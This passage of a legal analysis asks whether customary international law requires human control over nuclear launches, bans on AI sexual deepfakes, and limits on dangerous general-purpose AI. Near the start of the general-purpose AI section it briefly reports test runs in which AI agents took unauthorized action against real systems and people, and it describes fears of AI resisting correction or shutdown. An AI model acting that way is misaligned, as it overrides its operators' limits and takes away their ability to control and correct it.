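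Finally, a poll can rebut a government's claim that only campaign groups object or that its own citizens are indifferent, but it does not count as an objection by the state. If a government ought to respond to another state's claim and doesn't, its silence can count as acceptance, even if polls show that most of its citizens strongly object.

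## Human control over nuclear launch decisions

The military powers often resist rules on autonomous weapons that most people in polls favor, but they have been much more willing to promise that a machine will never decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which does not confirm having them. These states are among the specially affected states, and seven of them have publicly endorsed human control over launch decisions. If they regarded it as a legal duty, a customary rule would be close.

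Nuclear command, control and communications is the network of satellites, radars, computers, people and procedures a government uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and pass on the order. Governments could use artificial intelligence at any of these stages. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. A promise that a person will decide on launch does not guarantee that anyone in Petrov's position will check the warning, because a president with ten minutes and only a computer's assessment to go on would still be making the decision.

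### What the nuclear powers have promised

The statements of the first seven states below come from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| State | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to a treaty conference, May 2026: keep a human "in the loop" in all cases | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
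| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022: human political control "at all times" | Its nuclear weapons |
| France | Joint paper with the United States and Britain, August 2022: "maintain human control and involvement" | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use |
| China | Joint affirmation with the United States, November 2024: "the need to maintain human control" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
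| Russia | Report to the 2026 treaty conference: human judgment plays "a decisive role" | The field of nuclear weapons |
| India | Foreign secretary, February 2026: decisions "will remain under human control" | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Submission to the UN: supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it | Decisions on use |
| North Korea | Law of September 2022: automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the command system | No promise of human control |
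| Israel | No comparable statement | |

The 2022 joint paper was written for a conference of the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, asked China and Russia to match it, The News International reported. That September, at a summit in Seoul on military AI, 60 countries endorsed the paper's wording. They included the United States, Britain and France, but not China or Russia, the other two permanent members of the Security Council, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). In November the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

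The promises differ in how much of the launch process they cover. The American, British and French wording includes actions that inform the decision, so it covers the handling of a warning like Petrov's. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision, and Russia's phrase is too general to show what it excludes. Under the reasoning in the *Asylum Case*, a court could find agreement only on the narrowest common point, that a person makes the final decision. North Korea's law casts doubt even on that, although the word "automatic" in the law may mean that officers carry out orders given in advance.

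None of these governments said that international law requires human control. The US Congress wrote in its defense act for 2025 that positive human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions "is the policy of the United States". Dean called human control "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour", and governments use similar words for voluntary rules in UN talks on cybersecurity. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the United States also treated human judgment and control as useful guidance for obeying the law, not as existing legal requirements, in the 2025 Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

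Russia told the UN that human control over weapons with AI was "an important constraint", but it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. Pakistan comes closest to expressing a legal belief. It argued in Geneva that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control and judgment, though it was discussing autonomous weapons in general.

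A lawyer could try to derive a duty to keep launch decisions under human control from older rules, as with uncontrolled drone attacks. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice left open only whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake. Someone has to judge whether it is, and a system that launches on a sensor reading does not make that judgment. This is a good argument, but the nuclear powers have not adopted it.

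### The General Assembly's demand

Mexico brought the issue to the General Assembly in 2025, after consultations that began in July. Its delegate promised that the draft resolution would create no new process and cost nothing, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). On 1 December the Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, by the United Nations count. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that no nuclear-armed state voted for it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other six voted against.

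In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. "Demands" is strong language, but the Assembly cited no legal rule as the basis for it. It also urged nuclear-armed states to adopt and publish "national policies and doctrines" that keep such systems from starting decisions on nuclear use on their own, and it described the French and British position as "long-standing policy". By the International Law Commission's criteria, this is a call for good policy rather than a declaration of existing law. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026.

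The opponents did not reject human control. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France spoke also for Britain and the United States. It objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the possible benefits of AI, then repeated the three countries' "long-standing commitment" to human control in the same words as in 2022. The negative votes are therefore weak evidence that these governments oppose the content of a rule requiring human control. But earlier in the speech, France had repeated the three countries' position that the nuclear ban treaty does not contribute to customary law. Its delegate was thinking about customary law and still described human control only as a commitment.

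Other delegations explained their votes a few days later, in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. Switzerland voted yes but complained that the text did not address what is special about human control in the nuclear field. Egypt voted yes but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition only for the nuclear powers to "turn their back".

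Zimbabwe (2025) read the text as a "clear and unequivocal demand" for total human control, but insisted that its vote was no license to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Many supporters of the nuclear ban treaty share its worry that a rule about who may order a launch can seem to accept that some launches are lawful. They can support the demand as a stopgap, but have reason to avoid calling it a legal rule.

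### Practice that nobody can see

Even if the nuclear powers called human control a legal duty, it would be hard to show that they practice it. Governments closely guard how their warning systems connect to their weapons. Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. People who worked on it have said that a small crew in a bunker still had to act. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service, but other governments cannot check how much of it is automatic.

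Hidden conduct does not count toward customary international law because other states cannot respond to it. If Russia or the United States secretly removed a person from part of the launch chain or put one back, other states could not object to the removal or rely on the reversal. No state has launched a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so states have no visible conduct from which to infer how a launch decision works.

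Despite the secrecy, the American act of Congress and the published strategies count as practice. But these texts would have to supply nearly all the evidence of both practice and legal belief, and they are weak evidence of legal belief. The Arms Control Association adds that the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions for this use of AI and are not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle. Publishing doctrines, as the Assembly asked, would produce better evidence. Governments could describe who must authorize a launch without revealing codes or locations. However, the Assembly's request is "without prejudice to national security" and leaves any reporting to UN forums voluntary.

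### France's promise to stop atmospheric tests

A state can also bind itself by making a unilateral promise. The leading authority is a pair of cases that Australia and New Zealand brought against France in 1973 over atmospheric nuclear tests at Mururoa, a South Pacific atoll. France denied that the International Court of Justice had jurisdiction, refused to appear and went on testing. In June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be in a position to move to underground explosions after that summer's tests. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference in July that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. The foreign and defense ministers later made similar statements.

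In December 1974 the Court held, by nine votes to six, that France had bound itself to stop and that the dispute therefore no longer existed. A unilateral undertaking, oral or written, binds a state if the state gives it "publicly, and with an intent to be bound", even if no other state accepts it, replies or gives anything in return. The duty rests on good faith, because other governments may trust the declaration and are entitled to expect the state to honor it. The judges added that a statement limiting a state's freedom should be interpreted narrowly.

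The Court relied on the substance of the French statements and the circumstances in which France made them to conclude that France intended to be bound, although no French official had said that France was assuming a legal obligation. Judge Federico de Castro, who dissented, thought the statements were political, and Australia had not considered them a firm undertaking. The judges may have welcomed a way to end the case without ruling on whether nuclear testing was lawful.

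A chamber of the Court was more cautious in 1986. Mali's head of state had told a journalist that his government would accept an African commission's decision on its border with what is now Burkina Faso, even if the line ran through Mali's capital. The chamber held that this statement did not bind Mali. It reasoned that Mali and its neighbor could have signed an ordinary agreement, whereas France in 1974 could hardly have made its intention known to the whole world except by declaration.

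### Whether the launch statements bind

The launch statements easily meet the condition of publicity, and most come from people or documents that can represent a state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can commit their countries, while other ministers can do so only within their own field. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The two presidents could have made a binding promise, but a finance minister's television account of their conversation is poor evidence that they did. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the arrangement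 will work.

States' promises about human control over nuclear launches are less clear than the French promise that the International Court of Justice held binding in 1974. France promised to stop atmospheric nuclear tests after that summer, and anyone with air-sampling equipment could check whether it had. "Human control" has no agreed meaning, and "a decisive role" is vaguer still. Britain's promise to maintain human political control "at all times", regardless of any use of AI, is the clearest, and India's is nearly as direct. A court that applied the 1974 judgment generously might hold Britain to a narrow duty not to let a machine decide to launch.

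The International Court of Justice would probably decide that the British government did not intend its promise of human control over nuclear weapons to be legally binding. The promise appears in a defense strategy, which a later government may replace, and the General Assembly recorded the British position as policy. The Court's 1986 reasoning also counts against reading a legal obligation into these texts, because the nuclear powers could make an agreement among themselves. The good-faith argument still has some force, because a government that repeats a promise for years and asks its rivals to match it invites them to rely on it.

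A government that did want to bind itself could remove the doubt in a few sentences. Its president or foreign minister could declare that the state undertakes, toward all other states and as an obligation under international law, never to launch a nuclear weapon unless an authorized person has decided on that launch. The declaration should define what that person must be able to do, and prohibit machines from making or carrying out the decision by default if people fail to respond. It should also state when, if ever, the government may withdraw it. Egypt provided a model in 1957, when it declared how it would run the Suez Canal, stated that the declaration was an international instrument and registered it with the United Nations.

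The exact terms of a state's promise would matter. When France announced a new series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen its case. The judges refused, because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with tests in the atmosphere. A state that promised human control over "the decision to use" nuclear weapons would likewise have made no promise about the software that interprets its radar.

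### A rule for nine states

The nuclear powers could, in principle, also develop a custom that applies only among themselves, which lawyers call particular custom. In a 1960 case between Portugal and India, the International Court of Justice accepted that two states could have a custom of their own. For more than a century, first Britain and then India had let Portuguese civilians and goods cross the territory between Portugal's coastal district of Daman and the Portuguese enclaves inland. The Court held that this practice had given Portugal a right of passage for them. It found no such right for troops, armed police or weapons, which had crossed only with permission.

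Particular custom usually applies among neighboring states or within a region, but the International Law Commission accepts that a shared activity or interest can also link the states concerned. Having nuclear weapons could be such a link. The test is stricter than for general custom, however. Every state in the group must follow the practice and accept it as law toward the others, so a majority of the nine nuclear-armed states could not bind the rest.

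A rule requiring human control in all nine nuclear-armed states is out of reach for now. North Korea's law conflicts with such a rule, and Israel could hardly accept a duty as a nuclear-armed state without admitting that it is one. The other seven would need to turn their policies into acknowledged duties. A rule among the United States, Britain and France is more plausible, since they already use the same wording. Secrecy would also matter less, because presumably only those three would need to know each other's practice, and allies could show each other procedures that they would not publish. But a mistaken launch between rivals is the greater danger, and the United States and China have exchanged only general assurances.

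A particular custom would also give no rights to states outside the group it binds, although fallout would reach many of them. A declaration addressed to the whole world, like France's in 1974, would give those states a promise to rely on, and a single nuclear power could make one without waiting for the other eight.

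## AI-made sexual images of real people and children

Governments have mostly made statements about human control over nuclear launches, but they have changed their own laws on AI-made sexual images. Image generators can turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude, and some companies sell "nudification" apps mainly for this purpose. In early 2026, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, caused global outrage by producing sexualized pictures of people without their consent, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). Governments do not openly defend such pictures, but their statutes give little sign that they think international law requires a ban.

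### What the statutes punish

The main US federal law on these images is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, signed on 19 May 2025. It applies to a "digital forgery", an intimate image of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published the image online without consent, and either meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a child and the publisher meant to humiliate the child or arouse someone. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act does not punish someone who makes an image and keeps it, or a company that sells the software used to make it.

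The European Union bans the sale and use of AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. The ban comes from a regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 (ComplexDiscovery, *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*, 2026), and it has applied since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban also covers systems sold without reasonable safeguards (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026), so it can apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

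Other countries had acted earlier, some of them before AI tools were widely available.

| Country | In force from | What the law forbids when the person shown is an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | December 2018 | Making a montage that puts a person into a nude or sexual scene |
| Singapore | January 2020 | Distributing an intimate image, including an altered one, or threatening to |
| South Korea | June 2020, wider since October 2024 | Making or distributing a sexual deepfake; since 2024 also possessing, buying or watching one |
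| China | January 2021 | Forging a person's likeness with information technology (a civil wrong) |
| South Africa | December 2021 | Disclosing an intimate image, whether real or simulated |
| England and Wales | January 2024, wider since February 2026 | Sharing a real or fake intimate image; since 2026 also making or requesting a fake one |
| Australia | September 2024 | Sharing a sexual deepfake, with a higher penalty for someone who also made it |

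These countries have very different legal traditions, which helps to show that the practice is representative. But their laws overlap only in part. South Korea makes it a crime to watch a sexual deepfake, while the US federal Act does not cover making one and showing it to nobody. In China, the person shown can sue under the civil code. Under the reasoning in the *Asylum Case*, a court could find common practice only where the laws coincide. They roughly coincide on the rule that a person must have some legal remedy against anyone who publishes a realistic fake sexual image of them without consent.

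Some convictions are poor evidence even for that rule. WeProtect Global Alliance's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* notes that some countries prosecute people who spread intimate images under general anti-pornography laws. Such laws protect public decency, so the consent of the person shown may not matter. The International Law Commission advises that how a state interprets and applies a statute may count for more than its wording, so a ban that prosecutors ignore adds little evidence.

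### Legislation as evidence of legal belief

Legislation counts as state practice even when it concerns only a country's own residents, so the statutes are good evidence for the first element of custom. They are much weaker evidence for the second, the belief that international law requires the practice, because lawmakers usually explain the statutes without mentioning international law.

In the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, who helped steer the EU ban through Parliament, said that nudification apps harm "real people, overwhelmingly women" and are meant to humiliate them. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the ban as a way to protect citizens. The American Act does not mention international law. Lawmakers would have had the same reasons to act if no international duty existed.

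Countries often pass similar laws without any international duty to do so. Nearly every country punishes drunk driving, but one that stopped would not break a promise to other countries or violate their rights. Likewise, the statutes on sexual images show that states consider themselves free to punish this conduct, but not that they consider themselves obliged to under international law.

The International Court of Justice has sometimes given national statutes much more weight. In a 2012 case between Germany and Italy, whose courts had allowed victims of Nazi crimes to sue the German state, it treated national laws on foreign states' immunity as practice "of particular significance". But a legislature that writes an immunity law decides when its courts may judge another government, so it has to consider what it owes that government. Lawmakers can write a law against sexual deepfakes without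 thinking about other states, because it deals with private offenders.

A legislature can put its legal belief on record. Canada's Crimes Against Humanity and War Crimes Act of 2000 declares that the crimes it takes from the Rome Statute were already crimes under customary international law in July 1998. A parliament that wanted its law on sexual deepfakes to help create custom would have to go further and assert a duty to punish. The preamble could declare that customary international law obliges every state to make publishing such images a crime, and that the act carries out this duty. A minister could also say so when introducing the bill, since the Commission accepts such statements as evidence, but general references to dignity would not be enough.

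Lawmakers have little reason to claim that customary international law requires them to pass a law. They already have the power to pass it, and a minister who made that claim would invite the opposition to ask for proof.

### Children and the treaties

For images of children, states' conduct is much more uniform, but treaties already require most of it. The United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child* (2000) obliges its parties to punish people who produce or distribute child pornography, or possess it in order to distribute it. It defines the term as "any representation, by whatever means" of a child in real or simulated explicit sexual activities, or of a child's sexual parts for primarily sexual purposes. That wording is broad enough to cover an AI-made picture of a real child. The UN lists 176 parties, including the United States, and the Dutch government's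 treaty database adds Fiji and the Solomon Islands, which ratified later.

When one of these states punishes someone for making such a picture, it may only be keeping its treaty promise, and few states remain outside the Protocol. The American lawyer Richard Baxter pointed out in 1970 that the more states join a treaty, the harder it becomes to prove that its rules are also custom. The Dutch list records Ireland, Kenya, Ghana, Cameroon, Liberia, Zambia and Nauru as having signed the Protocol without ratifying it, and Singapore signed only in November 2025.

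Singapore is the most useful of these because it made child abuse material a specific offence in 2020, well before it signed. But it had already joined the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child, which obliges its parties to take measures against the use of children in pornography. Every UN member except the United States has joined that convention, and the United States has joined the Protocol. So every UN member has some treaty duty on the subject, and a court could not find one whose conduct clearly came from custom alone.

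State practice is still uneven. WeProtect, an alliance that works against online child abuse, reports that several countries do not criminalize the possession or distribution of child sexual abuse material. Any of these countries that are parties to the Protocol would normally be breaching it by failing to punish distribution. Their inaction would not prevent a customary rule from forming unless they defended it as permitted by international law.

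States disagree more deeply about whether realistic AI-made sexual images of invented children must be a crime. In 2019 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that monitors the Protocol, encouraged states to cover such images. In 2002 the US Supreme Court had struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images of invented children because it violated freedom of speech. American law still covers obscene images of invented children and images that use the likeness of an identifiable child. Denmark, Malaysia and Belgium have declared that the Protocol's definition covers only visual material, which excludes AI-written stories but does not affect AI-made pictures.

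States had to confront this disagreement when they negotiated the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Article 14 requires parties to punish online child sexual abuse material, but a state may limit the crime to material that represents an "existing person". *New UN Cybercrime Treaty Opens Door to Pedophilia and Legalizes Child Sexting*, by the conservative Catholic campaign group C-Fam, attacks this option. The title exaggerates, since the article lets states leave some material unpunished but legalizes nothing by itself. According to the Commission, a treaty that expressly allows reservations to a rule may suggest that the rule is not custom, though this does not settle the question. By the same reasoning, the option to limit the crime suggests that the negotiators probably did not think every state already had to punish images of invented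 children.

In the August 2024 talks, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo came closer than most governments to making a legal claim. The draft punished conduct committed "without right", which they argued implied that some exploitation of children could be lawful. Digital Watch, a site that summarizes digital policy talks, reports that they considered this contrary to their national laws and to the Convention on the Rights of the Child. They were relying on a treaty, so even this objection is not evidence of custom.

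The cybercrime convention is not yet in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatures but only three of the forty ratifications required, and the United States has not signed. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU join, and attached the convention's final text in the *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025).

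The best candidate for customary international law in this field is a duty to punish people who make or distribute sexual images of real children, whatever technology they use. No government claims a right to permit such images. A court might never have to decide whether the rule is custom, because it could almost always apply a treaty instead.

### Adults and older rules

No worldwide treaty requires states to punish fake sexual images of adults. Article 16 of the cybercrime convention covers distributing intimate images without consent, but it defines an intimate image as a recording of something that was private at the time. An AI-made picture does not record an event, so on its ordinary meaning the article excludes most deepfakes. If the negotiators had believed that custom already covered deepfakes, Article 16 was an obvious place to include them.

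No treaty requires these laws, so they are better evidence than the laws on children. Brazil, South Korea and South Africa chose to pass them. EU members will soon be harder to count in the same way, because a 2024 directive on violence against women gives them until June 2027 to punish the publication of sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm. A member that passes such a law next year may be doing so because EU law requires it.

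The best argument that states already have a duty to act against sexual deepfakes starts from a more general rule. In 2017 the UN committee that monitors the convention on discrimination against women concluded that the prohibition of gender-based violence against women, including online violence, had become customary international law. Most victims of nudification apps are women. The International Law Commission allows some deduction, with caution, of a specific rule from a general one that states have already accepted. A lawyer could therefore argue that a state that does nothing about sexual deepfakes fails in its duty to protect women from violence.

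This argument resembles the one that derives a duty to control autonomous weapons from the laws of war, but it is weaker because states have accepted the general rule less clearly. The committee's members are independent experts, so its conclusion matters only as far as governments agree with it, and the United States never joined the convention. Even if the general rule is custom, a state could claim to satisfy it by ordering platforms to remove the images or by letting victims sue. The rule would entitle victims to some protection but would not clearly require states to criminalize the conduct.

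### Protests against states that host the services

A company can run a nudification app from one country while most of its victims live in another. The way the victims' government complains to the host government could be the best evidence of a customary duty. Asking for help in shutting down the app is a request for cooperation and implies no legal duty. The complaint would express opinio juris if it said that the host state was violating customary international law by allowing an app it knew about and had the power to stop.

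The host government's reply would matter as much. If it said that it did not know about the service or was already investigating, it would be accepting that it could be held responsible. If it said that its own law permits the service and that international law leaves the choice to each state, it would be rejecting the rule. One exchange would prove little, but a series of exchanges among countries from several regions, including the countries where the main AI companies are based, could show a general belief that the rule is law.

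Governments' response to Grok fell far short of such letters. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. Indonesia's communications minister called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights, which is closer to legal language than the reasons EU lawmakers gave for their ban. But the two governments were pressuring a company. To support a customary duty, they would have had to tell the United States, where xAI is based, that it was breaking international law by failing to act.

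A government making this claim could start with the existing rule that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The International Court of Justice stated this rule in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, when it held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged two British warships. But a deepfake violates the rights of the person shown, so the protesting government would have to explain why it also violates the rights of the state. It could do so most easily if both governments already accepted a duty to protect people from such images, which is the duty it would be trying to prove.

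A host state could also provide good evidence by acting against its own interests. For example, a government might close a profitable service whose victims were all foreigners and say that customary international law required it to, giving up tax revenue to protect people who cannot vote for it. If the victims were children, the government would probably cite the Optional Protocol instead, because a treaty is easier to prove than custom. That would help the children just as much but add nothing to customary law.

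## Limits on dangerous general-purpose AI

Fears about the most capable AI systems are harder to turn into a rule than objections to sexual deepfakes. A deepfake injures one identifiable person, and governments broadly agree about what is wrong with it. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, and the same abilities might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Many people also fear a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and nobody can correct it or shut it down. Minor versions of this have already happened. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two leading developers described AI agents that took unauthorized action against real systems and people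 during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs.

These fears could lead to binding law in two ways. States might come to accept a new customary rule on advanced AI, or a court might find that their general duty to prevent serious harm to other countries already covers such AI.

### Calls from outside government

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do and that nobody may use it for. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly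 agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported doing so. The signers ranged from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping people in charge of AI, has similarly mixed supporters, including an actors' union and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

Agreement across such different groups is some evidence of a shared moral conviction, and polls on AI risk also support this. But the Martens Clause, the usual legal basis for giving that conviction weight, is part of the law of war, and these calls mostly concern what companies build in peacetime. Under the ordinary test for customary international law, private statements are neither state practice nor opinio juris, and a former president signs as a private person. Even if governments had made these calls, the wording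 would be a problem, because asking for a ban usually implies that none exists.

Pope Leo XIV is harder to classify because he leads the Catholic Church and also heads the Holy See, which signs treaties and sends diplomats to the United Nations. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. On 30 October he told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles are already known and that the world needs institutions to apply them, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). If a Holy See diplomat told the United Nations that customary international law forbids some kind of AI, that would be a legal claim on behalf of a body that can take part in international law. But an encyclical is moral teaching, and the October speech did not accuse any state of breaking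 the law.

### What governments have said

Governments made their first joint statement about the dangers of the most capable AI models at a British summit in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, declared that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The declaration is good evidence that these governments knew of the risk, but it does not help to show a customary rule, because they promised to cooperate without saying that the law required them to do anything.

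The United States proposed resolution 78/265, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. It called on states and others to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that "pose undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights". No government opposed it, which makes it stronger evidence than the divided votes on nuclear weapons. But the resolution leaves out military AI, deals mostly with spreading the benefits of AI, and contains no rule about losing control of it. At most, it supports the claim that existing human rights law applies to AI.

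American support did not last. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign even the non-binding declaration of the next major summit, in Paris. At the UN meetings that Klare (2025) describes in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, senior government and industry officials spoke of the need for more international scrutiny. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". A government that objects this openly would be well placed to claim later that it was a persistent objector. But it would first have to object to a specific rule, and nobody has yet stated one clearly enough.

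The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Natorski finds that companies and campaigners take part in AI diplomacy, but that states decide what to commit to and have mostly chosen non-binding commitments.

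Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Guterres speaks for the UN, not for its members, and he leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). His call could matter legally if governments respond to it.

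Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, have gone further with a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models," mentioned in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Both leaders speak for their states, so their words count as practice. The words would count as opinio juris only if the leaders said that international law already requires such control. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at this year's General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. Their concerns presumably ranged from jobs to weapons, so the count measures attention to AI rather than agreement on a rule.

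### What governments have done

Schwab and colleagues looked for provisions on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions without a leading developer, counting the European Union as one. The sample excluded the United States and China. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing major risks, testing models, prohibiting some uses, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally required developers to test their models. The prohibitions concerned how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system is able to do. A customary limit on dangerous abilities would need laws that restrict what systems are able to do.

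The EU's AI Act, a regulation that binds companies directly, does impose duties on the developers of models that carry "systemic risk". But the EU has few such developers. Treaties add little. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is open to countries outside Europe, obliges its parties to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. As of March 2026 eighteen countries and the EU had signed it and none had ratified it, according to Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*

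The United States and China build most of the leading models, which makes them specially affected states. Since 2023 China has required security assessments for many generative AI services offered to the public, mainly to control what the services say. In the United States, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety standards in January 2025, while California passed a law that year imposing safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A court could not infer a limit on dangerous AI from these measures because they show no common practice, and none of these governments has said that custom requires its laws.

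### The duty to prevent harm across borders

A lawyer who starts from an existing duty does not need to show any of this. States have long owed each other some care about what happens on their own territory. In the early twentieth century, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 arbitrators held Canada responsible, ruling that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, provided that "clear and convincing evidence" proves the injury. The Corfu Channel rule of 1949, which could also support a protest over nudification apps, is broader because it covers any act contrary to other states' rights.

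The International Court of Justice later made the environmental duty more precise. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the court said states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond any state's territory. In a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay about pulp mills on a shared river, it said a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment.

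The standard is due diligence, a duty to make a proper effort. Suppose a government licenses a chemical plant near its border, inspects it regularly and orders repairs when inspectors find a fault. If the plant leaks anyway, the government has probably met its duty, but if it never inspected the plant, it has probably breached that duty, even though the owner caused the leak.

### The climate opinion of 2025

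On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied this duty to climate change in an advisory opinion requested by the General Assembly. It was only the Court's fifth unanimous advisory opinion, according to the American Society of International Law. The governments taking part generally agreed that custom obliges states to prevent significant environmental harm. Some argued that the duty covered only direct harm from one country to another, such as fumes from a smelter, and not a global process to which every country contributes. The Court disagreed, because its 1996 statement had already included areas beyond national control, and held that the duty also applied to global environmental concerns.

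The judges said due diligence requires a state to have laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, with enough monitoring to make them work. The state must also seek out scientific information, assess risks, and notify and consult other states where appropriate. It must take current standards into account, including non-binding ones. More capable states must do more. For climate change the standard is "stringent", because scientists have established the danger beyond dispute and it affects every state. The Court also found that customary law obliges states to cooperate in protecting the environment.

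Kishwar, Sahani and Tyagi (2026), in *Customary International Law and the ICJ's Climate Advisory Opinion*, object that the Court could hardly have found general and consistent practice when most countries are doing too little about the climate. That would be a strong objection if the judges had announced a new customary rule on emissions, but they asked whether climate change fell within an older rule that the participants accepted. On this approach, states' poor record shows that many may be breaking the rule, not that the rule does not exist. The objection has more force against the older rule itself, because the Court relied mainly on its own earlier statements and did not survey what states had done.

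This reasoning appeals to people worried about AI because a general duty can cover a danger nobody had in mind when the duty developed. Governments would not first have to build up decades of practice on AI.

### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the fullest case that states already have to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle. Under its best-known version, which states adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

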